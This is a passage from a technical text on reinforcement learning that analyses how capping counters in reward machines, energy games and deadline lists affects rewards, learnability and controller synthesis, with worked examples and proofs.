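2. If the counter is at most t × d after t steps, it is at most (t + 1) × d after the next one.
3. An episode ends after H steps or sooner, so the counter never exceeds H × d.

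The capped machine never uses the saturating or the rejecting rule, so it goes through the same control states and counter values as the unbounded machine and gives the same rewards. The proof requires no assumptions about the environment or the agent, and with several counters it applies to each one separately.

Bester and colleagues use this bound to define their state space. They consider only tasks with a fixed maximum trajectory length, and let each counter range up to that length multiplied by the largest increment in the machine's transitions. Their definition of the machine puts no limit on the counters, but the agent learns in the decision process of a capped machine with an exact cap.

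The number d must be the largest total rise in a counter during one step, including rises from silent moves, which change a counter without using up a step. In the maze, the machine built up its path code by adding 4 repeatedly. If it makes those additions silently between two steps, d = 4 is too small, because it gives a cap of 40 for ten steps, while the code of a ten-step path can be as high as 1,048,575.

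The bound is often higher than necessary. In the warehouse, the shortest history that exposes a saturating cap of K has 2K + 2 steps. With K = 8 this is exactly 18 steps, which fits into an episode, but with K = 9 it is 20 steps, which does not. The smallest exact cap is therefore 9, half the general bound. The excess matters more with two counters. For episodes of 1,000 steps in the office, the bound gives about 300 million product states, even if the mail room never holds more than three letters.

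The guarantee no longer holds if someone later lengthens the episodes. Suppose the designer keeps K = 9 but allows 30 steps. As before, each take earns 1 and an exit with the counter at zero earns 20. With an unbounded counter, the best plan is to take 14 items, return them all and leave, which earns 34. With the capped counter, the agent can take 20 items, return 9 and leave with the other 11, which earns 40. The machine has not changed, so the designer gets no warning. A cap of 18 would have stayed exact up to 37 steps. It is safer for the program to calculate K from the current episode length, or to stop with an error when a counter is about to exceed K.

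### How much a horizon must cost

With this bound, the number of states grows with the length of the episode. Some growth is unavoidable for any task that no finite machine can represent. *Lower bounds for the state complexity of probabilistic languages* (2019) defines the automaticity of a task as the number of states in the smallest deterministic automaton that classifies every sequence of up to n events correctly. The automaton may be different for each n, just as the horizon bound gives a different capped machine for each H. *Automata theory on sliding windows* (2017) cites Karp's theorem that if no finite automaton represents the task at all lengths, the automaticity is at least (n + 3)/2 for infinitely many n.

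The task with letters and coffees comes within a factor of about two of this minimum. If H is odd, an agent can complete the task with at most (H − 1)/2 letters, because it also needs a step for each coffee and one for the exit. The rejecting rule with K = (H − 1)/2 is exact because it fails only agents that could no longer succeed. The machine for this rule has H + 2 states, not counting the unreachable one.

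For some tasks, a horizon reduces the number of states much more. *Lower bounds for the state complexity of probabilistic languages* gives an example in which a sequence of length n is valid if roughly its first log n symbols reappear immediately after a marker. A machine for sequences of every length needs a different state for every possible beginning, because any early symbol may matter if the sequence becomes long enough. If the length is at most n, only the first log n symbols can matter, and the number of states grows in proportion to n. For the marked palindromes of the previous section, the number of states still grows exponentially with the horizon.

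### Guessing a hidden state

Karp's theorem is about automata that must classify every history correctly. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) shows that the number of states needed can also grow with the horizon under a weaker requirement, that the rewards be right only on average.

Their example has a hidden state, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and does not change while the agent waits. At each step the agent sees a signal that shows the true state with probability q, where 1/2 < q < 1. The agent can then wait for another signal or guess the state. A guess ends the episode and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. This reward depends only on the hidden state and the guess, but a reward machine that reads observations and actions cannot see the hidden state. The machine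 must give the same expected return as the environment for every policy based on the history of observations.

After k signals that all show 1, the probability that the hidden state is 1 is

P(k) = q^k / (q^k + (1 − q)^k).

For q = 0.8 this is 80% after one signal, 94.1% after two and 98.5% after three. Every further signal raises it, but it never reaches 100%. The proof uses this steady rise:

1. Choose a number k, and let h be the history in which the agent has waited and seen k signals, all showing 1. Compare two policies that wait at every other history. At h, one of them guesses 1 and the other guesses 0.
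2. The two policies lead to the same events unless h occurs. If it does, the first earns P(k) on average and the second earns 1 − P(k), a difference of 2P(k) − 1.
3. The machine must give both policies the right expected return. The probability of h and the discount are the same for both, so they cancel. The machine's rewards for the two guesses at h must therefore also differ by 2P(k) − 1.
4. The machine's reward for a guess depends only on its state, the latest signal, the guess and the blank observation that follows. Only the machine's state can vary with k here. If it were in the same state after k signals as after some other number m, the two differences would be equal. But P(k) and P(m) are different, so the states must be different too.

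If an episode contains at most H observations, including the blank one after the guess, k can be any number from 1 to H − 1. The machine therefore needs at least H − 1 states. Without a horizon, k has no limit, so no finite machine is enough.

The published proof differs at the first step. It uses policies that always guess after a fixed number of signals, whatever the signals show, and calculates their returns only when every signal shows 1. Averaged over all signals, such a policy is right half the time whichever guess it makes, so its expected return does not determine P(k). In a later lemma about another task, Malegaonkar and colleagues use policies that differ at a single history, and the same comparison repairs the proof here.

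The machine can meet the requirement by storing only a counter n, the number of signals for 1 minus the number for 0. The odds in favour of 1 are (q/(1 − q))^n, so the order of the signals doesn't matter. A machine with one state for each value of n from −(H − 1) to H − 1 has 2H − 1 states, so the number of states required for horizon H is at most about twice the proven minimum.

Malegaonkar and colleagues also show that a finite machine exists if the observations can lead to only finitely many probability distributions over the hidden state (and over the state of any machine that determines the rewards). The machine can then use one state for each distribution and output the average reward under it. In the guessing task, each further signal for 1 produces a new distribution, so the number of distributions is finite only if there is a horizon.

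A machine that knows the time can use less memory, but only if the time is stored outside the machine. Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2023), in *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory*, note that three states are enough to tell two hypotheses apart with an arbitrarily small error if the machine's rules may change from step to step. They exclude such machines from their survey because the clock is itself memory. Storing the time for up to H steps takes about log H bits, or about H states.

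### Forgetting most of the evidence

The guessing task also shows how a saturating cap goes wrong. If signals are correct 80% of the time, q/(1 − q) is 4, and a lead of n signals for 1 gives odds of 4^n. Suppose the designer caps the counter at 3 in both directions, and the agent then sees ten signals for 1 followed by four for 0.

| | True lead | Capped lead | True probability of 1 | Probability implied by the capped lead |
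|---|---|---|---|---|
| After ten signals for 1 | 10 | 3 | 99.9999% | 98.5% |
| After three signals for 0 | 7 | 0 | 99.994% | 50% |
| After a fourth signal for 0 | 6 | −1 | 99.98% | 20% |

In the first row the cap does little harm, because both probabilities are close to 100%. It does more harm later, when three contrary signals cancel everything the capped counter recorded. After a fourth, the machine gives a reward of 0.8 for guessing 0, although this guess is right only about once in 4,097 cases.

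An agent that can guess at any time and maximises the capped machine's discounted reward never gets into this situation. The machine's reward is at most 64/65, and it reaches that maximum as soon as the lead is 3 in either direction. Waiting longer can't increase the reward, so the agent guesses before the counter overflows. It still has a 1.5% chance of error, which it could have reduced by waiting, so the cap adds at most 1.5 percentage points to its error rate.

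The cap matters more if someone else chooses when the agent has to answer. When the true state is 1, each signal moves the capped lead up with probability 0.8 and down with probability 0.2, but the lead stays where it is if the move would take it out of range. In the long run, each value occurs four times as often as the one below it. An agent that guesses by the sign of the lead, and at random when the lead is 0, is then wrong about 1% of the time, however many signals have arrived. With an unbounded counter, the error rate would tend to zero.

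No other finite machine removes the error completely. Managoli and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing*, restate Hellman and Cover's result for the smallest long-run error of a machine with S states and fixed rules. When signals are right 80% of the time, this error is 1/(1 + 4^(S−1)). The counter capped at 3 has seven states, for which the limit is 1/4,097, or 0.024%. Hellman and Cover approach this limit with a saturating counter that, when a contrary signal arrives at either end, moves inwards only with a small probability. The counter therefore spends nearly all its time in the two end states, and it is rarely in the wrong one because getting there takes six moves against the evidence.

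The ordinary counter wastes some of its states. Raising its cap by one adds two states and divides its error by about 4, whereas adding two states divides the best possible error by about 16. An ordinary reward machine can't use the remedy directly because its transitions are deterministic.

### Discounting instead of a deadline

Many reinforcement-learning tasks have no step limit but discount later rewards. Capping the counter can then leave values almost unchanged, even if the count eventually exceeds the cap.

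Suppose rewards lie between 0 and R and each step raises the counter by at most 1. With a cap of K, the capped and unbounded machines pay the same rewards for the first K steps of every history. After that they can differ by at most R per step. The first of these later steps has weight γ^K, the next γ^(K+1), and so on. For any policy, the values under the two machines therefore differ by at most

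e = γ^K · R + γ^(K+1) · R + … = γ^K · R / (1 − γ).

This also limits what the agent loses by training on the capped machine. Write V for a policy's value with the unbounded counter and V_K for its value with the capped one. Let π be the best policy for the unbounded counter and π_K the best for the capped one. Then:

- V(π_K) is at least V_K(π_K) − e, because the two values of the same policy differ by at most e.
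- V_K(π_K) is at least V_K(π), because π_K is the best policy under the capped machine.
- V_K(π) is at least V(π) − e, again because the two values differ by at most e.

Together these steps give V(π_K) ≥ V(π) − 2e, so the agent loses at most 2e. If the capped machine gives at least as much reward as the unbounded one on every history, the third step loses nothing, and the total loss is at most e. If it gives no more reward than the unbounded one on every history, the first step loses nothing, and the total loss is again at most e.

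For γ = 0.99 and K = 1,000, γ^K is about 0.000043, so e is about 0.0043R and the loss is at most about 0.0086R. The largest possible value, from receiving R at every step, is 100R. If the machine gives a reward only once, as in the task with letters and coffees, the two values differ by at most γ^K · R, or about 0.000043R.

| Discount γ | e for K = 100 | e for K = 1,000 | Smallest K for which e is at most 0.01R |
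|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0003R | practically 0 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 36.6R | 0.0043R | 917 |
| 0.999 | 905R | 368R | 11,508 |

A cap that is safe at one discount factor can be too low at another. At γ = 0.999, a cap of 1,000 allows an error of up to 368R when the largest possible value is 1,000R. The cap needed for a given error grows somewhat faster than 1/(1 − γ). If one step can raise the counter by d, the designer must also multiply the cap by d, because a counter capped at K is then safe for only K/d steps.

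### Small losses and large violations

The discounted bound measures reward discounted from the start of an episode. With γ = 0.99, all steps after the thousandth together carry only 0.0043% of the total weight. In a run of a million steps, an agent could therefore behave correctly for the first thousand and incorrectly for the other 99.9% with hardly any effect on its discounted value.

In an extreme version of the warehouse task, there is no step limit and the counter is capped at 1,000. An agent that takes 3,000 items, returns 1,000 and leaves receives the 20 for a correct exit, although it still has 2,000 items. The reward arrives at step 4,001 and is worth less than 10^−16 when discounted to the start of the episode, so the capped and uncapped machines assign almost the same value to this plan.

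The guarantee also weakens as the counter fills. At a count of 900, only the next 100 steps are certain to be unaffected. From there, the two machines' values can differ by up to 36.6R, the same as for a new episode with a cap of 100. Once the counter is full, the next reward may already be wrong, and the bound becomes R/(1 − γ), the largest value possible. A policy that is nearly optimal from the start of an episode can therefore be very poor in the states it reaches later.

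This is a problem when the discount is used only to make learning easier and the designer cares equally about the first item and the thousandth. The designer should then base the cap on the length of the actual run and check undiscounted counts recorded outside the machine.

### When finite experience is enough

The convergence theorem for Q-learning gives no bound on how much experience an agent needs before its policy is good. A stronger guarantee is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The designer chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ. After a finite number of samples, the algorithm must produce a policy within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples may depend on ε, δ, the task and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the environment's transition probabilities, which aren't given to the agent.

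In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) study an agent that has to maximise the probability that its infinite run satisfies a formula of linear temporal logic, which Lodaya and Sreejith extended with counting. Yang and colleagues prove that such a guarantee with a polynomial number of samples exists if and only if the formula is finitary, meaning that for some fixed H, the first H steps always settle whether the run satisfies it. For example, "the light is on for the first two steps" is finitary, but "the agent eventually reaches the goal" is not, because an agent that has not arrived after a million steps may still arrive later.

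The proof uses two environments that an agent can hardly tell apart. Both start in a state g. In the first, action 1 leads to the goal with probability p, action 2 leads to a trap with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays in g. In the second, the two actions are swapped. The best policy in each is to repeat the action that can lead to the goal, which eventually reaches it with probability one.

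An agent learns which environment it is in only when it sees a transition out of g. The probability that N samples include no such transition is at least (1 − p)^N. In that case the agent has no evidence, and whatever it chooses is wrong in at least one of the two environments with probability 1/2 or more. To keep the failure probability at δ or below in both environments, it therefore needs

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

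For δ = 0.1, this is 1,609 samples if p is 0.001 and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of samples is enough for every environment.

Yang and colleagues then extend the argument to every non-finitary formula. Each such formula has a run that repeats a block of events forever, but after any number of repetitions, some other ending would reverse the outcome. They label the states of the two environments with these events, so that satisfying the formula is equivalent to reaching the goal. Conversely, they turn a finitary formula into a task with rewards over a fixed number of steps, for which a PAC algorithm already exists.

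A deadline removes the difficulty because it makes every policy nearly optimal in the hardest environments. Suppose the agent has to reach the goal within 100 steps and ε is 0.1. If p is below 0.001, even the right action succeeds less than 10% of the time, so every policy is within 0.1 of the best. The agent therefore only has to identify the right action when p is at least 0.001, and 1,609 samples are enough for this pair of environments with δ = 0.1.

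Yang and colleagues also tested several existing algorithms on these environments, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. They estimated how often each algorithm learned a policy within 0.1 of the best. The number of samples needed for a 90% success rate rose steeply as p fell.

Capping a counter doesn't make a task finitary the way a step limit does, though a designer could easily confuse the two. In the letter task with K = 2, an agent can hold two letters for a million steps before delivering the coffees, so no fixed number of initial steps determines whether it will succeed. If success counts equally whenever it happens, the cap gives a finite table but not a finite-sample guarantee. A limit of H steps gives both, because the first H steps decide the outcome even with an unbounded counter, and the cap K = H × d is then exact.

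Step limits can be awkward to write in temporal logic. Yang and colleagues point out that "a holds for 100 steps" needs a formula with 100 parts, one for each step. A counter capped at 100 expresses the same condition with a single rule.

A guarantee is also possible if the designer knows the smallest transition probability in the environment, because the number of samples can then depend on it. Alternatively, an algorithm can report whatever ε it has reached when its time runs out, although this may be 1, in which case there is no guarantee.

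Another option is to discount rewards. In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) prove that a PAC guarantee exists for any rule that scores infinite runs if, for every ε > 0, there is an H such that runs with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. They use this condition to show that discounted reward machines are PAC-learnable.

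The same condition covers discounted counter machines with bounded rewards, even if the counters have no cap. Rewards after the first H steps can change the score by at most γ^H · R / (1 − γ), whatever the counters contain. This is the error bound derived above with H in place of K. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01R, a prefix of 917 steps is enough. However, the 2023 theorem only requires the number of samples to be finite, not polynomial as in the earlier result, so an agent may still need far more experience than a designer can provide.

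## Batteries and full memory lists: caps that make a task harder

In the warehouse, a saturating cap let the agent earn reward while still holding items. When the counter records something the agent needs, such as battery charge, the same kind of cap can only make reward harder to earn.

### Three rules for a full battery

An energy game takes place on a graph whose edges have whole numbers, which may be negative. A player moves from state to state along the edges, and each edge adds its number to a battery level, which here starts at zero. The player loses as soon as the level drops below zero. In some games the player only has to keep moving forever, and in others it must reach a target state. Two-player games add an opponent who chooses the edge in some of the states, so the first player needs a plan that works against every choice.

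There are three common rules for the top of the range:

- With no upper limit, the battery stores any amount of charge.
- With a weak upper bound, surplus charge is lost and the level stays at the maximum. This is the saturating rule.
- With a strong upper bound, a charge that would take the level past the maximum loses the game. This is the rejecting rule.

*Infinite Runs in Weighted Timed Automata with Energy Constraints* (Bouyer, Fahrenberg and colleagues) introduced the weak bound. *Reachability Games with Relaxed Energy Constraints* (Hélouët, Markey and Raha, 2019) compared all three rules in games with a target. The weak bound suits electric vehicles, an example from *ω-Regular Energy Problems* (2022). The strong bound suits a pump described in *Average-energy games* (Bouyer, Markey and colleagues, 2015). The pump fills an oil accumulator for a machine, and for safety the oil must stay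 between a minimum and a maximum level.

The table shows the level after each step on three paths, with a capacity of 5.

| Path | No upper limit | Weak bound | Strong bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4, +4, −6 | 4, 8, 2: survives | 4, 5, −1: fails | 4, 8: fails |
| +4, +4, −5 | 4, 8, 3: survives | 4, 5, 0: survives | 4, 8: fails |
| +4, −3, +4, −3 | 4, 1, 5, 2: survives | 4, 1, 5, 2: survives | 4, 1, 5, 2: survives |

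The first and third paths both gain 2 units overall, but only the third spends charge before the battery overflows. Another +4 would raise the level from 2 to 6, which loses the game under the strong bound. Under the weak bound, the level stops at 5, and the player can alternate +4 and −3 forever.

### Why the cap can only take charge away

Let p₁, p₂, … be the numbers along a path. Write uᵢ for the level after i steps with no upper limit, and wᵢ for the level with a weak bound W. Then

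uᵢ₊₁ = uᵢ + pᵢ₊₁ and wᵢ₊₁ = min(W, wᵢ + pᵢ₊₁).

1. Both levels start at the same value, so w₀ = u₀.
2. Suppose that wᵢ ≤ uᵢ after some step. Then wᵢ₊₁ ≤ wᵢ + pᵢ₊₁ ≤ uᵢ + pᵢ₊₁ = uᵢ₊₁, so the inequality also holds after the next step.
3. The capped level therefore never exceeds the unlimited one. If the capped level never drops below zero, neither does the unlimited level.

Every path that survives with the cap also survives without it, so the cap is conservative. The path +4, +4, −6 survives only without the cap. The same argument with two different caps shows that raising the cap never makes a surviving path fail. *Reachability games with relaxed energy constraints* (Hélouët, Markey and Raha, 2020), the extended version of the 2019 work, uses a similar induction to prove that, on a given path, a battery that starts with more charge never ends with less.

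The total charge lost to the cap is the amount by which the highest unlimited level so far exceeds W. If the battery has already lost D units, the unlimited level is W + D when the battery is full, so the battery loses more only if the unlimited level rises above W + D. On the path +4, +4, −6, the highest unlimited level is 8, so the battery loses 3 units and ends at 2 − 3 = −1.

A path that survives with no upper limit therefore also survives under the weak bound exactly when its level never falls more than W below an earlier peak. The total charge doesn't matter. If the player alternates +4 and −3, the unlimited level rises forever but never falls more than 3 below a peak, so a cap of 3 is enough. The general bound from the previous section would give a cap of 4,000 for an episode of 1,000 steps.

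All of this assumes that the unbounded counter defines the intended task. But if the real battery holds only 5 units, the correct machine has a cap of 5, and an unbounded counter would reward plans that the battery can't support.

### A test for the direction of the error

The warehouse counter obeys the same inequality, but the warehouse agent needs a low count and the battery agent needs a high one. For any saturating counter, the cap is conservative or exact if a lower recorded count can only make reward harder to obtain, but it may be permissive if a lower recorded count can make reward easier to obtain.

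Whether a lower level makes the task harder depends on everything that can happen later in the episode. Suppose a robot's battery must never fall below zero during a trip but must hold at most 1 unit on arrival, so that the robot is safe to ship. A lower level makes the trip harder and the final check easier. With a cap of W = 5 and a starting level of 0, the path +4, +4, −5 would leave 3 units in an unlimited battery, but the capped counter reads 0 and the machine wrongly gives the reward. The path +4, +4, −7 would leave 1 unit in an unlimited battery, but the capped counter drops below zero and the machine wrongly rejects the path.

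The designer can check transitions one at a time instead of examining whole histories. In *Galois Energy Games*, Lemke and Bisping (2025) call an energy game monotonic if every change that is possible at one energy level is also possible at every higher level, and starting higher never leads to a lower result. They show that if a starting budget is enough to win such a game, every larger budget is enough too. For a reward machine, the designer can check that a higher count never blocks a useful transition and that no transition reverses the order of two counts. If a final test accepts one count, it must also accept every higher count.

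A strong bound fails this check. With a capacity of 5, the path +4, −3 works from a level of 1 but not from a level of 2, because adding 4 would take the level to 6. Bouyer and colleagues note that under a strong bound, a larger starting charge can fail where a smaller one is enough. The rejecting rule is still conservative, since every overflow leads to failure. The direction test therefore applies only to saturating counters.

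How much harder a conservative cap makes a task depends on whether the agent can split the work into smaller parts. In an example from Lemke and Bisping, a researcher brings ten shots of espresso from a coffee maker to a guest in his office, and the number of cups he has limits how many shots he can carry at once. The usual way back takes two units of time. A shortcut passes the head of department, who may delay him or take a cup. With a lower cap, he can still be certain of delivering all ten shots, but he needs more time: 20 units with one cup, 10 with two and 1 with ten.

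An agent whose battery is capped at 5 units can never complete a task that requires a single action using 6 units. The designer will at least notice the problem, because the agent will never succeed in training.

### Checking whether any plan works

Before training, a designer may want to know whether any plan succeeds under a given cap. The table gives the results Hélouët and colleagues report on how hard this is to decide. These results assume a known graph without random moves, and numbers written in binary.

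| Upper bound | Survive forever, one player | Survive forever, two players | Reach a target, one player | Reach a target, two players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | P | NP ∩ coNP | P | NP ∩ coNP |
| Weak | P | NP ∩ coNP | P | coNP |
| Strong | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |

A problem is in P if an algorithm can decide it in time polynomial in the length of the input. It is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a program can check quickly, and in coNP if every "no" answer has one. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that can be solved with polynomial memory, and EXPTIME-complete problems are the hardest that can be solved in exponential time.

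A puzzle that Bouyer and colleagues use in a proof shows why the strong bound is harder. The player has to choose some of the numbers 3, 5 and 7 so that they add up to exactly 10. In the corresponding game, which has a capacity of 10, the player passes three chargers worth 3, 5 and 7, may skip any of them, and then faces a drain of 10. Under the strong bound, the level before the drain must be at least 10 to survive it and at most 10 to avoid overcharging, so the player has to find the selection that totals exactly 10, which is 3 + 7. With n chargers, there are 2ⁿ possible selections. Under the weak bound, the player can use every charger. The level rises to 3, then 8, then 10, where it is capped, and the drain takes it to 0.

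Two entries in the table need a qualification. Hélouët and colleagues credit the paper that introduced weak bounds with proving that surviving forever with one player under a strong bound is PSPACE-complete. That paper proves only that the problem is in PSPACE and is NP-hard, and *Average-energy games* credits the completeness result to a different source.

The other entry is the problem of surviving forever with one player under a weak bound. Bouyer and colleagues say that a slight change to a standard method for finding loops that gain charge is enough to solve it. *ω-Regular Energy Problems* disputes this. The standard method finds these loops by detecting that the charge level keeps rising, but a level already at the cap can't rise, so the method may miss a loop that the player could repeat forever.

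For games with a target, Hélouët and colleagues avoid the problem by recording two numbers for each loop that a player can complete from an empty battery: the highest level reached and the final drop from that level to the level at the end of the loop. If the loop gains charge from an empty battery, enough repetitions bring the level at its end to W minus the final drop. For example, the loop +2, −2, +1 peaks at 2 and ends at 1, so its final drop is 1. With W = 5, repeating this loop raises the level at its end to 4 but no higher.

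### When the agent needs to know the level

Hélouët and colleagues use this loop in an example with a capacity of 5. The player starts at a junction with an empty battery, and entering the target uses up 5 units. The player can go round a small loop (+2, −2, +1) or a large one (+2, −5, +5). With no upper limit, five rounds of the small loop would be enough. Under the weak bound, the small loop alone never brings the player back to the junction with more than 4 units. The large loop brings the level to 5, but the player needs at least 3 units at the start to complete it. The player can therefore succeed by taking the small loop three times and then the large loop once before entering the target.

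The right move at the junction therefore depends on the battery level. The player may have to distinguish a number of situations exponential in the written length of the bound. Suppose each trip round a loop adds 1 unit and reaching the target uses 1,000,000. That number is short to write, but the player must go round the loop a million times before leaving. This simpler example needs just as much memory without a cap, so the memory requirement comes from the target rather than the cap.

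The player needs no such memory to survive forever when there is no upper limit or only a weak bound. Bouyer and colleagues prove that if any strategy works, one that depends only on the current state of the graph also works. At the junction, for example, the player could take the small loop every time. With a strong bound, however, the memory that the player needs may grow with the numerical value of the bound, according to Bouyer and colleagues in *Average-energy games*.

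An agent that learns over the product state space already observes the level, so it needs no further memory. A designer who wants a smaller table could hide the level, as in the example where the agent saw only the top of a stack. The result for surviving forever suggests that hiding the level can work under a weak bound, although it doesn't show that the agent will learn such a policy. If the agent has to reach a target, hiding the level can make the task impossible for a policy that depends only on what the agent sees.

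### A list of deadlines with a fixed length

Some tasks require a machine to remember several deadlines at once. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) builds reward machines from a language for conditions on measured quantities and time, such as "whenever the arm enters an outer region, it returns to the centre within 30 steps". Each entry into an outer region starts a new deadline with its own clock.

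Bozkurt and colleagues use a machine that keeps the deadlines in a memory list, together with an entry that detects new ones. Because the time between observations can be any real number, no fixed number of entries is enough for every run. The list nevertheless has a fixed capacity N, and the machine discards any new entry when the list is full.

The entries' probabilities sum to 1. When a new deadline starts, the machine splits the probability involved equally between the new entry and the watching entry. An open deadline adds no reward. If the agent meets the deadline, the deadline's probability moves to an accepting state and adds reward from then on, but if the agent misses it, that probability moves to a rejecting state and never adds reward. At each step, the reward is a constant r times the total probability in accepting states, which include the watching state.

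In one example, the agent should stay between positions 3 and 5 and, whenever it leaves, return within one unit of time. Near the edges, the machine treats the agent as partly inside and partly outside, which encourages the agent to stay well inside the range. The table covers three observations, with r = 0.1. Bozkurt and colleagues calculate the rewards for a list with room for every entry, and the last column applies their rules to a list with room for two.

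| Position | What happens | Reward with enough room | Reward with N = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 40% outside: a share of 0.2 goes to a first deadline | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 5.0 | 50% outside: a share of 0.2 goes to a second deadline | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 3.8 | fully inside: the agent meets the second deadline, but is too late for half of the first | 0.09 | 0.07 |

With N = 2, the watching entry and the first deadline fill the list, so the machine discards the second deadline. The agent returns after only 0.3 units of time, but the share of 0.2 is lost, and every later reward is lower by 0.02.

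Discarding an entry has the same effect as moving its share to the rejecting state, which is the worst outcome the deadline could have had. A full list can therefore lower the reward at any step but never raise it, so the cap is conservative. If the machine instead returned the discarded share to the watching entry, the cap would be permissive. An agent could then fill the list and ignore every later deadline without losing reward, just as the robot can cross the walkway without penalty after its third crossing.

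Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with a return of 1, the highest possible, satisfies the condition with probability 1. The proof covers lists of any fixed length, because a single discarded share makes a return of 1 impossible. But open deadlines also reduce the return. An agent that leaves the region and comes back in time satisfies the condition but gets a return below 1, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

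### What a full list discourages

A full list discourages the agent from starting more deadlines, even if it would meet them all. How much reward the agent loses depends on the share each new deadline would have received.

If the agent clearly triggers a deadline each time, each new entry takes half of the watching entry's share. The first deadline gets 1/2, the second 1/4 and the tenth about 0.1%. With N = 50, the list is full after 49 deadlines, and by then the watching entry has almost no share left. The halving also causes a problem unrelated to the cap, because missing the first deadline reduces the agent's later reward by half, while missing the tenth reduces it by only 0.1%.

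The cap matters more when the agent spends many steps near an edge. Suppose the machine assigns a 4% probability to a trigger at each of these steps, so each new deadline takes 2% of the watching entry's share. After 49 such steps the list is full, and the watching entry's share is still 0.98⁴⁹, or about 37%. Another 50 such steps discard about 24% of the total, even if the agent always returns to the centre in time. The machine already encourages the agent to keep a margin from the edge, and the cap gives it another reason to stay away.

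These figures assume that settled deadlines stay in the list. Bozkurt and colleagues suggest removing them once the machine has accounted for their future reward. In their experiments, episodes last up to 500 steps, the time limit is 30 steps and the list's capacity, N, is 50. If each step takes one unit of time and starts at most one deadline, no more than 31 deadlines can be open at once. The watching entry brings the total to 32, so a capacity of 50 would be exact if the machine removed settled entries. If it kept them, the list might need 501 places to avoid overflowing.

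The experiments cover five simulated control problems, including a cart that balances a pole and several robot arms. The agent had to visit one outer region and then the opposite one, return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit, and stay within safe limits. Bozkurt and colleagues measured whether agents met this full condition separately from the machine's reward. Agents with the reward machine met it in all or nearly all test episodes. Agents that saw a history of observations or used a recurrent network did much worse, but they also received a different reward, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the memory list. The experiments used only one list capacity, so they don't show how much reward agents lose when the list is full.

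They also suggest combining entries with similar clock values into a single interval. The direction test can help a designer choose which clock value the interval should use. If the machine uses the oldest, no deadline in the interval expires late, so the error can only be conservative. If it uses the youngest, some deadlines expire late, and the agent can earn reward for returning after the time limit.

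## Tasks that never end: capping the number of good or bad visits

If a task has a deadline of 30 steps, we know within 30 steps whether the agent has met it. Some tasks never reach a point where success or failure is settled. Suppose a robot patrols a building forever. The designer may want it to keep returning to the gate, with no limit on the time between visits. This is a Büchi condition, which requires the robot to visit some good state infinitely often. The designer may also let the robot stray into a private office at first, as long as it eventually stops. This is a co-Büchi condition, which allows the robot to visit some bad state only finitely often.

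Neither condition is finitary, because a robot that has visited the gate or the office a million times may never return to it.

Capping the count therefore changes both tasks. If the machine reports success after K visits to the gate, the robot can make K visits and then stop, so the cap is permissive. If the machine reports failure after more than k visits to the office, it fails a robot that visits the office k + 1 times and never again, so the cap is conservative. Neither cap is exact at any value, as long as the building allows that many visits. Both kinds of count are still useful, one for constructing controllers and the other for guiding a learning agent.

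### From "finitely many" to "at most k"

Bounded synthesis uses the cap on bad visits. It aims to construct a controller, a finite machine that reads an input and then chooses an output at every step. The designer supplies a linear temporal logic formula that the controller must satisfy whatever inputs the environment sends. If such a controller exists, the formula is called realizable. The method uses no rewards or probabilities.

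A program first translates the formula into a universal co-Büchi automaton. The automaton is nondeterministic, so a history can have several runs, and "universal" means that every run must visit bad states only finitely often. According to *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023), the automaton's size is at most exponential in the length of the formula. The translation also covers Büchi conditions, such as "keep returning to the gate". In that example, the bad state means "still waiting for the next visit", and a run that waits forever is in that state infinitely often.

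The program then replaces "finitely many bad visits" with "at most k". This makes the problem easier, as Balachander, Filiot and Raskin (2023) explain in *LTL Reactive Synthesis with a Few Hints*. Once a run has made k + 1 bad visits, no continuation can satisfy the bound, so every failure shows up after finitely many steps. The controller only has to avoid certain positions, which makes the task a safety game between the controller and the environment.

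A position in this game has one number for each automaton state q. The number is the largest count of bad visits on any run that currently ends in q, or −1 if no run ends there. After each event, the program updates it as follows:

new count for q = the largest count among the states that lead to q, plus 1 if q is bad.

If no active state leads to q, its new count is −1. Keeping only the largest count is enough, because any future that is safe for a run with more bad visits is also safe for a run with fewer. The game is permanently lost once a count reaches k + 1, which is the rejecting rule.

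### One call, with k = 0 and k = 1

Suppose people at the gate can call the robot, and after each call it must be at the gate at some later step. An automaton needs only two states for this task, p and w. A run in p always continues in p, and each call also starts a run in w, the bad state, which represents a waiting call. That run stays in w until the robot is at the gate, and then it ends. If the robot never comes, the run visits w forever.

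At each step, the environment decides whether someone calls, and then the robot chooses whether to be at the gate. The robot is always within one move of the gate. The table gives the next counts for p and w.

| Counts (p, w) | Call at this step? | Robot at the gate | Robot elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | no | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |
| (0, −1) | yes | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | no | (0, −1) | (0, 2) |
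| (0, 1) | yes | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |

With k = 0, the robot loses once w reaches 1, and the first call brings w to 1 whatever the robot does, so no controller wins. With k = 1, the robot loses only at (0, 2), which it avoids by going to the gate at the step after every call. In this task, k is the longest time a caller may have to wait.

*Sparse Positional Strategies for Safety Games* (Ehlers and Moldovan, 2012) describes the standard way to solve such games. The program starts with all positions and removes the losing ones. It then removes any position from which the environment can force the play into a removed one, and repeats this until nothing changes. For k = 0, it removes (0, 1) and then the starting position (0, −1), because a call leads from there to (0, 1). For k = 1, it removes (0, 2) and keeps the other two, so the controller wins.

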